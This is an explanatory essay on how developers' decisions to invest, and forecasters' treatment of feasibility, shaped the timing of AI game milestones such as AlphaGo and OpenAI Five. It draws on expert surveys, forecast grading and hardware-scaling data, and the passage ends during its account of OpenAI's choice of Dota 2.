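# How far developers' investment decisions set the timing of AI game milestones, and what that implies for forecasting general AI

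## When a milestone was possible, attempted and achieved

A game milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of play at a particular game, most often beating the best human players, which researchers treat as a marker of how far the field has come. Games lend themselves to this because the rules are fixed, somebody wins, and there are plenty of strong human players to compare a program with. The best-known early case is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Four later milestones come up again and again in arguments about forecasting AI:

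- Go, a board game of surrounding territory: AlphaGo, a program from Google's research lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016.
- Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five: OpenAI Five, from the AI company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions, the team OG, in April 2019.
- StarCraft II, a video game of economy and war in real time: DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's public ladder, in October 2019.
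- Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and break them: Cicero, from Meta, the owner of Facebook, finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game in an online league, a result Meta published in November 2022.

Forecasters disagree about how to interpret these dates. On one view, programs improve at a fairly steady rate, and a milestone arrives when the trend line crosses the human level. On the other, only a few academics and hobbyists work on a game for years until a rich company decides to spend heavily on it, so the date of the milestone depends mostly on when the company decides and how long the project takes. If the second view is right about games and also applies to general AI (a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do), then forecasting general AI partly means forecasting what companies will pay for.

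### Some terms from game AI

Performance trends in two-player games mostly use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, where a win is worth one point. Equal players score 0.5 each, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, treats the range from about 2200 to well over 3000 as the distance from amateur to professional Go, and places Lee at around 3500. A forecaster can plot the best program's rating each year and extend the line to estimate when it will reach the champion's. But the ratings don't show how many people worked on each program or how many machines it used.

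A program that looks ahead builds a tree of possible positions, starting from the current one and branching for each legal move and reply. In Go the full tree is far too large to examine, so strong programs came to use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples it. In each round, the program follows promising branches, with some allowance for those it has hardly tried, and adds a new position at the end. It estimates who is winning there (originally by finishing the game with quick, partly random moves) and uses the estimate to update every position on the path. After many thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has explored most. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that proposed moves and judged positions. More processors complete more rounds in the same time, so a program can become stronger without any new ideas.

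In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts towards the choices that won. It needs no human opponents and can generate as many games as the hardware allows. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimates that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games this way, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's lifetime.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce the finished program. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, large results from 2014 to 2016 took between 0.1 and 10 petaflop/s-days. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition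 network, to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo. Much of that rise came from higher spending. *Interpreting AI compute trends*, by the small AI forecasting group AI Impacts, puts the cost of the computation behind AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million and finds that the cost of the largest experiments grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

### Three dates for one milestone

The feasibility date of a milestone is the earliest date a well-resourced lab could have reached it if it had tried. The attempt date is when a well-resourced lab began serious work on the milestone. The achievement date is when a system publicly met it.

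The achievement date is roughly the later of the feasibility date and the attempt date plus the time the project takes. If a game becomes feasible in 2012 and a capable lab needs a year for it, a lab that starts in 2010 will struggle until 2012 and succeed then, so the state of the technology sets the date. A lab that starts in 2018 will succeed in 2019, seven years after the game became feasible, only because nobody with enough money was interested earlier. The two cases look much the same in the record of public results.

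Of the three dates, only the achievement date is reliably public, and even that depends on how the milestone is worded. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in 2019, but it fell short if the milestone was beating the very best players. Attempt dates come out piecemeal, in later interviews and papers. Nobody observes the feasibility date directly. A success proves that the milestone was feasible by then, and a well-funded failure suggests that it was not yet feasible. If nobody tried, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the lack of a success.

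The definition of "feasible" also needs a limit on how long a lab may take. A lab given ten years might invent the missing method, and it would then be unclear whether the milestone was feasible at the start of the ten years or at the end. The best-known survey of AI researchers included such a limit.

### What the 2016 survey asked

In May and June 2016, a few weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey on the future of AI. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 replied. The survey covered general AI and 32 specific tasks, and each respondent saw four of the tasks, chosen at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs in the field, having chosen to try, "could implement it in less than a year". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would actually make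 that choice (full wording in AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

So respondents were forecasting when a task would become feasible, not when anyone would attempt it, which was deliberately left out. Allowing for the year of work, a task that became feasible in this sense in mid-2019 might not be publicly achieved until mid-2020, even if nobody delayed.

Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. The other half estimated the probability that it would be achieved within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Their median is the point at which the average curve reaches 50%. Five of the tasks asked for expert-level play at a game. The table shows the paper's medians for these, in years from 2016, alongside the typical answer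 from each half of the respondents.

| Game | Standard to meet | Median in the paper | Years to a 50% chance, from those who named years | Chance within ten years, from those who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds (catapulting birds at towers of blocks) | Beat the best human players on new levels | 3 | 4 | 90% |
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | 70% |
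| StarCraft II | Beat the best humans at least half the time, from video of the screen | 6 | 5 | 70% |
| All Atari console games | Outperform professional testers on every game with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Go with human-scale training | Beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | 8.5 | 10% |

Between 24 and 42 people gave forecasts for each of these milestones, with the fewest for StarCraft. The Go task is harder than the one AlphaGo had just done, because it rules out AlphaGo's hundred million games of self-play. The forecasts for it also depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who named years put a 50% chance of success 8.5 years away, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty. The paper's figure of 17.6 years averages these two groups, whose answers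 are hard to reconcile.

In late 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked a new sample of researchers about 18 of the tasks. They changed the question to when each task would be "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check that. They pointed out that a task is achieved only if it is feasible and somebody chooses to pursue it, so if researchers' beliefs had not changed since 2016, their dates should have been later. For 13 of the 18 tasks, however, the dates were earlier. For Angry Birds, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of success moved later, from mid-2020 to late 2022. Perhaps the new respondents expected labs to leave the game alone for a while, or perhaps three more years without a win had made it look harder. The data cannot separate these explanations.

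The feasibility wording is still in use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that used the same definition and the same 32 tasks with a much larger group. The expected dates were on average one year earlier than in a 2022 survey.

### Grading the forecasts in 2023

Forecasts of when a milestone will become feasible are hard to grade, because feasibility leaves no public trace until somebody acts on it. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the survey's forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed labs a year to do the work, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years out with what labs had publicly shown by the time of grading. He used only the respondents who had named years, because the earliest checkpoint for the others, ten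 years, had not yet arrived. His medians are therefore those in the fourth column of the table, which are close to the paper's for most games but far from it for Go.

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He added up the experts' probabilities and got about 9, so they forecast the total number well.

He also computed a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random gets about 0.33 on average. The experts got 0.21. The score would have been roughly 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been sooner by the same factor. Shuffling the forecasts among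 the tasks gave 0.31, so the experts knew something about which tasks would come first.

AI met milestones in games and robotics more slowly than the experts forecast, and those in text and coding faster. Seven of the 32 tasks involve playing games well. Five are in the table, and the other two are playing a random computer game after ten minutes' practice and beating novices on half the Atari games after twenty minutes' practice. Levermore marked one of the seven, poker, as met. His method rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had stated, and by that method they expected 2.7 of the seven to be met.

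That shortfall could mean that the games were harder than the experts thought, or that they were feasible but no lab seriously tried. The grading doesn't show which, because Levermore had to treat public achievement as the measure of feasibility. He acknowledges that a milestone can be feasible without having been achieved, but he did not correct for this. Zhang and colleagues think the Angry Birds task may have been feasible but that no large actor had put in the effort.

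It would be natural to suppose that this treatment simply makes the experts look worse than they were. For the count it does something definite: it can only turn feasible tasks into misses, so the true number is 10 or more, if his other verdicts stand. The Brier score is less obliging. Changing a verdict from "not met" to "feasible" changes the squared error from p² to (1 − p)², where p is the forecast, a difference of 1 − 2p. Spread over 32 tasks, this works out as follows for the games in the table:

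- StarCraft and Angry Birds each carried a forecast of 50%, so the verdict makes no difference to the score whichever way it goes.
- Go with human-scale training and the full set of Atari games each carried a forecast of 10%, so calling either one feasible adds 0.8 / 32, or 0.025.

If both of the latter were feasible by the deadline, the score rises from 0.21 to about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The experts' forecasts for those two games would then have been too late, although the public record makes them look about right. This may be true of Atari at least, since Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark. So 0.21 is a fair score for the experts' forecasts as predictions of public achievement, though nobody had asked the experts to predict that. As a score for their feasibility forecasts,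 it could be too high or too low, and two or three disputed verdicts are enough to change whether the forecasts look useful or useless.

### The argument in numbered premises

The claim that investment decisions set the dates of milestones can be broken into steps. A funded attempt here means a project with far more staff, computing power or data than earlier work on the same game.

1. Before the funded attempt, the performance trend in each game reflected small efforts.
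2. A funded attempt could leave that trend within a few years.
3. So the decision to make the attempt fixed the achievement date.
4. Forecasters modelled the trend and did not model the decision.
5. General AI is like these games in the respects that matter.

Anyone who forecasts general AI by extending a performance trend, without accounting for when developers will commit the money, can be wrong by years.

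In 2016 Brundage came close to stating the first, second and fourth premises, though cautiously and only for Go. He argued for tracking several states of the art at once, one for small teams with modest hardware and another for large expert teams with much more. He wrote that it should always have been possible to expect some improvement on the small-team trend once someone applied new effort, data and hardware to the problem. He thought it unclear whether AlphaGo beat a trend that accounted for these inputs, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

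The 2016 survey also offers some opinion on the second premise. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI as a whole would have made over the previous decade with fewer resources. The median answers reported by AI Impacts are 40% less with half the funding and 30% less with half the researcher effort. Respondents evidently thought that money mattered, though somewhat less than proportionally. However, these are guesses about an entire field. In one neglected game, a single project can multiply the total effort many times over in a year, a much bigger change than a halving.

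The third premise does not follow from the first two, although the word "so" suggests it does. According to the first two, a rich lab moves fast once it starts. But the decision to start fixed the date only if the game had already been feasible, or nearly so, for some time. If labs instead wait until a game is about to become feasible, the feasibility date determines the attempt date, and a forecaster who understood the technology could have predicted both without knowing anything about company budgets. The dispute over games is mainly about how long each milestone had been within reach before a lab attempted it, which is a question of fact.

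The fourth premise is true of some forecasters. The 2016 respondents left out investment decisions because the instructions told them to, so anyone who read their three-year estimate for Angry Birds as the date of an actual win was misreading it. Others in the field did consider such decisions. Brundage reports that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first victory generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. This kind of reasoning has since spread. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, because many labs were optimising their models for it. Their reasoning was sensible, but some of their forecasts were near 90% and the scores ended up nearer 80%.

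The fifth premise extends the argument to general AI. The surveys give it some support, because their questions about "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) come with a similar instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents in 2016 gave an even chance of such machines within 45 years, and those in 2023 gave an even chance by 2047. Both forecasts are about feasibility, so anyone who wants to know when such a system will exist also has to estimate who will pay for it and when.

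Respondents may not distinguish feasibility from adoption even when told to. In the 2023 survey, a separate question asked about the full automation of every occupation, which seems to be nearly the same event, but the forecasts did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. They raise the possibility that some people read this question as asking when employers would use the machines, contrary to its wording.

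## Go and the effort behind its performance trend

Go can be used to check two premises of the argument directly. The first is that the performance trend before the funded attempt reflected small efforts, and the second is that a funded attempt could break from that trend within a few years. There is a long public record of computer Go from before any large company spent heavily on it, and DeepMind later published how AlphaGo's strength varied with the number of processors.

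### Computer Go before 2014

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan for stronger players. Each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before play begins. Professionals have a separate dan scale, and even a low-ranked professional beats nearly every amateur. Early programs were so weak that in 1998 strong players could give one 25 to 30 stones and still win.

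The difficulty was judging who was ahead, as David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, explains on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode *David Silver*). A chess program can add up the pieces on each side. In Go, strong players rarely capture anything, so both sides have about the same number of stones, and the difference between them is territory that may not take shape for another few hundred moves.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom developed for Go in 2006, avoided this problem by simulating random play to the end of the game. As a doctoral student, Silver worked on MoGo, one of the first strong programs to use the method. MoGo reached master level on a small nine-by-nine board.

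Progress on the full board was visible on KGS, an online server that ranks both people and programs, up to 9 dan. In June 2011, a player recalled in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that the program Zen had been only 1 dan about two years earlier. That month, a version of Zen reached 5 dan in fast games, and another version reached 5 dan in slower games in January 2012. By March, players were discussing 6 dan in the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). One of them remembered that many people had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall.

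Go programs did stall, but at a higher level. In 2012 Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with handicaps of five and four stones. In 2013 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone handicap. In January 2016, nearly four years after the March 2012 thread, an experimental version of Zen briefly held a rank of 7 dan.

Few people worked on these programs. Aja Huang, later one of the main builders of AlphaGo, entered his own program, AjaGo, in the annual Computer Olympiad about ten years before the Lee Sedol match, as Leiden University (2016) reported. He did badly, then wrote a stronger program, Erica, which won in 2010. Coulom was one of his doctoral supervisors. Fuego, an open-source program, was a larger effort by the field's standards. University of Alberta researchers built it with contributions from IBM and elsewhere, as they described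 in IEEE Spectrum (2014). The programs also ran on modest hardware. Brundage looked for Go programs that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) and found none before AlphaGo.

So the trend did reflect small efforts. It is less clear whether the small scale caused the stall. Silver thinks tree-search programs plateaued at amateur dan level however much work people put into them. Nobody had tried a company-sized effort, so his claim went untested, but it suggests that spending more on the old method alone might not have improved the programs much.

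### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast was that computers would need another decade to beat the best human players at Go. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), which announced the program, attributes this view to unnamed experts. Ten years later, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), by DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, still described the victory as a decade ahead of what many experts had thought possible. Coulom was one of these experts. He knew computer Go as well as anyone, and in 2014 he told *Wired* it would take about ten years.

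Brundage thinks the ten-year forecast became famous partly because people picked the forecasts that made the better story. He knew of no careful survey of expert opinion on Go, and he cited two shorter forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

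Yamashita's 2011 forecast extrapolated the progress of small teams and gave nearly the right year, which complicates the claim that trend lines fail because they ignore investment. But progress slowed after he made it, and the forecast came true because a new kind of project arrived at about the time the old trend would have got there if it had continued. Zen had gained about four ranks in the two years before the forecast, while programs gained one between March 2012 and January 2016. The same method, applied in January 2016 to that slower pace, would have put 9 dan, the top of the KGS ladder, nearly eight years away, and the level of the best professionals further off still. By then AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, in a match that DeepMind had not yet announced.

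A different extrapolation was much less accurate. On a mailing list for Go programmers, Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, calculated that programs would need 32 years to beat a professional in an even game, which surprised him because ten years felt about right. He had assumed that programs would keep using the same Monte Carlo technique and improve only through faster computers. He thought that better algorithms might take a decade off the total. Trend forecasts for Go thus ranged from four to 32 years, depending on whether the forecaster extrapolated playing strength or computing power.

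### How DeepMind came to scale up

According to Hurley in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, Google says the project began in 2013 with Silver and Huang. Other accounts say it began in 2014. Chris Maddison, a student advised by Ilya Sutskever of the research group Google Brain, joined in 2014. Silver told Hurley that the team worked on the project for about two years before the match with Lee.

AlphaGo started as a research question, not as an attempt to beat the world champion. In 2012, deep neural networks (networks with many layers of adjustable connections) suddenly became much better at recognising images. Silver, Huang and Maddison wondered whether the same kind of network could treat a Go board as a picture and pick a good move without searching ahead.

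In December 2014, Maddison, Huang and colleagues published *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, trained a 12-layer network on 27.4 million of them and tested it on the other 2 million. They trained it using 50 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once). The network predicted the human player's move 55% of the time, compared with 35% and 39% for some of the strongest existing programs. Huang, an amateur 6 dan, scored 52%, give or take 6 points, on a sample of the same positions.

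The network then played by simply choosing the move it rated most likely. It won 97% of its games against GNU Go, an older program that used traditional search. It also roughly matched Pachi, a good tree-search program, when Pachi made 10,000 random playouts per move. With 100,000 playouts, Pachi won 89% of the games.

Two results gave reason to invest more. First, play improved quickly as the networks grew. A small three-layer network beat GNU Go in 3% of games, a wider three-layer network in 62%, a six-layer one in 84% and the full 12 layers in 97%. Second, the ten-layer network did almost as well on new positions (54.5%) as on those it had trained on (55%). A network with nothing useful left to learn tends to memorise its training examples and do worse on new ones. The ten-layer network showed little sign of this, so a bigger one would probably play better still.

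A very small team could find this as well as DeepMind. That same month, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh got 44% accuracy with a smaller network, which also beat GNU Go consistently (Clark and Storkey, 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*).

DeepMind decided to spend more on Go because its network beat a dan-level player. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver recalls a bet within the group on whether a network with no search could beat a human at that level. It beat a new member of the team who could play at dan level. Silver says that from then on he regarded a win over the world's best players as inevitable, and he wanted DeepMind to be the one to do it. After many conversations, he and Hassabis decided to bring in more people and pursue that goal. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, Silver says that when a network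 alone reached amateur dan level, it was time to "hit the accelerate button".

Silver doesn't date the decision. The network was working by December 2014, and he says the October 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, followed "within the space of not so many months". This suggests the decision was made in late 2014 or early 2015.

When DeepMind committed itself to Go, it did not yet have an outstanding Go program. Maddison and colleagues combined their network with tree search, and the resulting program beat the network alone in 87% of games, an advantage of about 325 Elo points. Pachi, at 100,000 playouts, was about 360 points stronger than the network alone. The first combined program was therefore roughly level with Pachi and weaker than Crazy Stone. A forecaster who watched only the ratings of finished programs would have seen nothing unusual in those months.

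Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. By Google's dating, the purchase came after the project had started but before the scale-up. The purchase gave the team access to far more computing power. Silver and Hassabis write that AlphaGo needed a huge amount of it and that they made extensive use of Google's cloud service. Google also supplied its new tensor processing units (TPUs), chips it had designed for neural networks, in time for the match with Lee. None of these accounts gives a budget or shows whether DeepMind would have scaled up the project had it stayed independent.

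### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo uses two main neural networks to cut down its search. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Even in the 2014 version, the move an expert had played was among the ten moves the network ranked highest 94% of the time, so a search could ignore most of the board. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search needn't follow every line to the end of the game.

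DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy and value networks in stages. The policy network first learned to imitate strong human players from 30 million of their moves, until it could predict their move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing thousands of games against itself. The improved policy network played more games against itself, and the value network learned from them to predict the winner.

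During a game, AlphaGo searches in rounds, as earlier Monte Carlo programs did, but its networks play a part in every step of a round:

1. It starts at the current position and moves down the tree of positions it has examined so far. At each one it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of that move so far, and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus makes AlphaGo try likely moves early, and it shrinks as the evidence accumulates.
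2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, it runs the policy network to get probabilities for the moves there.
3. It estimates the winner in two ways, with the value network and with a quick playout to the end of the game, averages them, and updates the path as usual.

Earlier programs also had bonuses for promising moves, but they based them on much cruder knowledge, and they had no value network.

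Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo on a single machine won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs. AlphaGo also beat Fan Hui, a professional, five games to none. Brundage adds that Fan won two of five informal games played with less time to think, a result most news reports left out.

### Strength and the number of processors

In their January 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's researchers tested how much the program gained from hardware. They ran one version on different numbers of processors, always with two seconds per move, and rated each set-up on the Elo scale.

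| Set-up | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 |
| Many machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 47 |
| Many machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 142 |
| Many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 61 |
| Many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 28 |

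The networks and the search method are the same throughout the table, and the ratings span 987 points, a gap at which the stronger side should win more than 99% of games. The table covers only the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, not the computing power used to train its networks.

Brundage based his case on this test just before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Accounts of AlphaGo's leap usually compared the version with eight GPUs, or the large distributed one, with programs such as Crazy Stone, which used no GPUs and slightly fewer CPUs than AlphaGo's smallest version. Brundage wrote that this smallest version would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps not above the newest Zen. He also counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, more than on any previous Go program he knew of, and compared the effort to IBM's on Deep Blue. (Silver and a colleague told Hurley that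 the core team peaked at about 12, so Brundage may have been counting everyone who contributed.) Other groups were already making progress too. At Facebook, for instance, one or two researchers had been adding neural networks to a Go program.

Brundage concluded that people should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo than they were, though he still thought it impressive. His point about hardware is sound, but comparing against the smallest version makes AlphaGo's methods look weaker than they were. More than half of the 987 points came from adding a second GPU. The networks run on the GPU, and in 2014 the policy network took 0.15 seconds to process 128 positions, far too slow to keep up with the search. With one GPU and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was probably short of network evaluations most of the time. Two GPUs are still ordinary desktop hardware, and the two-GPU version was at least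 550 points ahead of the older programs, if Brundage is right that they were rated just below the one-GPU version. A player 550 points ahead should score about 96%. By that comparison, most of the gain in reaching a strong single-machine program came from the new methods, and the large processor cluster added the last few hundred points.

### What an effort-adjusted trend would have forecast

Suppose a forecaster in early 2015 knew that Google was about to spend heavily on Go. How much would that have changed the forecast?

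A simple effort-adjusted trend estimates the rating on new hardware as R = R₀ + g × log₂(C / C₀). Here R₀ is the rating of the best existing program on its usual amount of hardware, C₀, while C is the new amount of hardware and g is the number of Elo points the program gains each time its hardware doubles.

Maddison and colleagues' games give a rough value for g, the rating gain from more computation, because their network played without search, at a fixed strength. It won 47% of games against Pachi at 10,000 playouts per move and 11% at 100,000. Pachi therefore gained about 345 Elo points from ten times as many playouts, or 104 per doubling. Fuego gained only about 130 points in the same comparison, or 39 per doubling, with a wide margin of error.

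R₀ is the older programs' starting rating. AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games, which puts the eight-GPU version some 1,080 points above its average opponent, and that opponent at about 1,800. The strongest older programs were rated just below 2,181, according to Brundage. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,920 doubles the hardware about 5.7 times, which would have added between 225 and 595 points and brought the older programs to somewhere between 2,030 and 2,780.

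On the scale Brundage used, that would have been the level of a strong amateur or perhaps a weak professional, at least 700 points below Lee Sedol's rating of about 3,500. So a forecaster who counted only Google's hardware would not have predicted a win over Lee in 2016.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much the new methods contributed. AlphaGo's largest version, rated 3,168, was between 990 and 1,370 points stronger than the older programs. Extra hardware under the old methods would explain 225 to 595 of those points. That leaves between 40% and 84% of the gain, depending on which ends of the ranges one takes, for everything else: the networks, the better search, and the training and staff that made them possible. The true share may well be towards the upper end, because AlphaGo's own results show that each doubling of hardware helps less as programs get stronger, and because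 sharing a search among many machines wastes some of their work. Brundage suggested settling the question by running Crazy Stone on a cluster of AlphaGo's size, but nobody did. The question matters beyond Go because AlphaGo became evidence in a dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, over how abruptly AI improves.

If the computing power that a small team can afford doubles every two years, the 5.7 doublings in hardware alone would take about eleven and a half years. Google's money therefore gave DeepMind at once the machines that a hobbyist might otherwise have had around 2026. Subtracting those years from Hearn's 32 leaves about 20, and his own allowance for better algorithms reduces that to about ten, so the correction is large but does not account for the whole 32 years.

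Adjusting for staff is harder, because there is no curve of rating against number of researchers. AlphaGo's team was perhaps ten times the size of those behind earlier programs, and it included people who had spent years on computer Go. About a year before AlphaGo's first victory, specialists made this kind of adjustment by judgement when they agreed that a concerted effort by Google could speed up progress. Bowling may have done the same in setting his five-year maximum. In early 2015, a defensible forecast would have been something like "within five years if a company tries hard, and perhaps ten or more if none does". That is less precise than Yamashita's four years, but readers would have known to watch for a company making a serious effort.

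Brundage did a smaller version of this calculation before the match with Lee. He extrapolated the relationship between the number of GPUs and Elo in DeepMind's test from two seconds per move to about five minutes, and estimated that extra thinking time alone would bring AlphaGo close to Lee's rating of 3,500. He acknowledged that extra hardware might help less at higher levels. Because DeepMind was also improving the program in other ways, he thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. It won 4–1. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739, about 600 points above the version that had beaten Fan five months earlier.

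That pace is the best evidence that a funded attempt could quickly depart from the trend. The small teams had needed nearly four years to gain one rank on KGS. The funded team started with a program roughly level with Pachi, and its program beat a professional in under a year and Lee within about 15 months.

### AlphaGo Zero and the cheap copies

Later versions of AlphaGo played better on much less hardware. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs. AlphaGo Master ran on four TPUs in one machine, and DeepMind rated it at 4,858, about 1,100 points higher than the earlier version. Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

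AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, trained without human games. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. At every move in self-play, it ran a tree search guided by its current network. The search nearly always found better moves than the network would have picked alone, so DeepMind trained the next network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. Each stronger network then guided a better search. In an online question session, Silver said this method appeared to be much more stable than the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program can forget what it has learned. After three days of training, the program beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. After 40 days, it was stronger than every earlier version.

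The 30 million human moves turned out to be unnecessary. Silver had always seen them as a way to move faster and to understand one part of the problem at a time. They may still have been historically essential, since DeepMind decided to scale up because of a network trained on human games.

AlphaGo Zero was cheap to run but expensive to train. AI Impacts estimated that the computation behind it cost about $10 million, and most of the expense had shifted from playing matches to training. Training costs then fell quickly. Within a week of the AlphaGo Zero paper, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, which volunteers trained on their own computers. In February 2019 David Wu released KataGo, which can beat top professionals. He had made several improvements to the method and trained the program on computers belonging to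 his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. By Wu's account, KataGo used about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable projects, and needed 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs to overtake a strong program that Facebook had trained for two weeks on thousands of GPUs.

The low price of these replications is weaker evidence against the importance of money than it may seem. Wu and Pascutto knew the method worked because DeepMind had published it, and they had faster chips than DeepMind had in 2014. Most of DeepMind's spending went on finding a method, which meant paying for the team, the ideas that failed, and the versions it trained and discarded. The price of repeating a result in 2019 doesn't measure that cost. It does show that one programmer with a modest budget could reach the milestone once the method was known.

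It also bears on how long winning at Go had been feasible. If far less computation would have sufficed, a lab that knew the method could have won before 2016, though it is hard to say how much earlier. Brundage doubted that AlphaGo's algorithms could have produced a superhuman player on the hardware of 10 or 20 years before, and suggested that the project had perhaps only just begun to make sense. Deep networks like those AlphaGo used had succeeded at image recognition in 2012, and Silver and Huang were working on Go within about two years.

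## How labs chose Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and when they stopped

OpenAI chose Dota 2 and DeepMind chose StarCraft II when no existing method could play either game well, and each lab then looked for a way to win. AlphaGo, by contrast, began as a question about image networks, and DeepMind set out to beat the world's best players only after the network had turned out well. Dota 2 and StarCraft II therefore test more directly the third premise, that the decision to attempt a game fixed the date of the result. Both labs also chose to stop before they had mastered the whole game.

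### Why OpenAI picked Dota 2

In Dota 2, each of the ten players controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, chosen before the game from more than a hundred. A team wins by destroying a building in the enemy base, and a game usually lasts about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why the lab chose Dota 2 in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). The team wanted a hard game but had none in mind, so it went down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on the Linux operating system and gave outside programs no way to control a character. Dota 2 was the first game on the list without these problems. Synced (2018), an AI news site, adds that the team also looked at games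 on Steam, an online games shop.

OpenAI chose Dota 2 in November 2016, but its staff had other projects and didn't start until late December. In between, Valve, the game's developer, happened to release an interface for writing bots. Two people did the early work. Brockman packaged the game so that servers could run many copies of it, while Rafał Józefowicz spent about three months writing a bot by hand. Then a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, tried reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Within a week or two he had a bot that beat the handwritten one.

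In May 2026 Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Dota 2 had been his idea and that Pachocki's first bot trained on 16 processor cores (The Verge, *Brockman talks Dota 2*, 2026). He said the team doubled the number of cores each week, expecting the gains to run out, but they never did. Brockman is a party to the lawsuit and was recalling events from nine years earlier, but his account fits what his colleague Szymon Sidor said in 2017, that scaling up algorithms they already had was usually the fastest way to improve.

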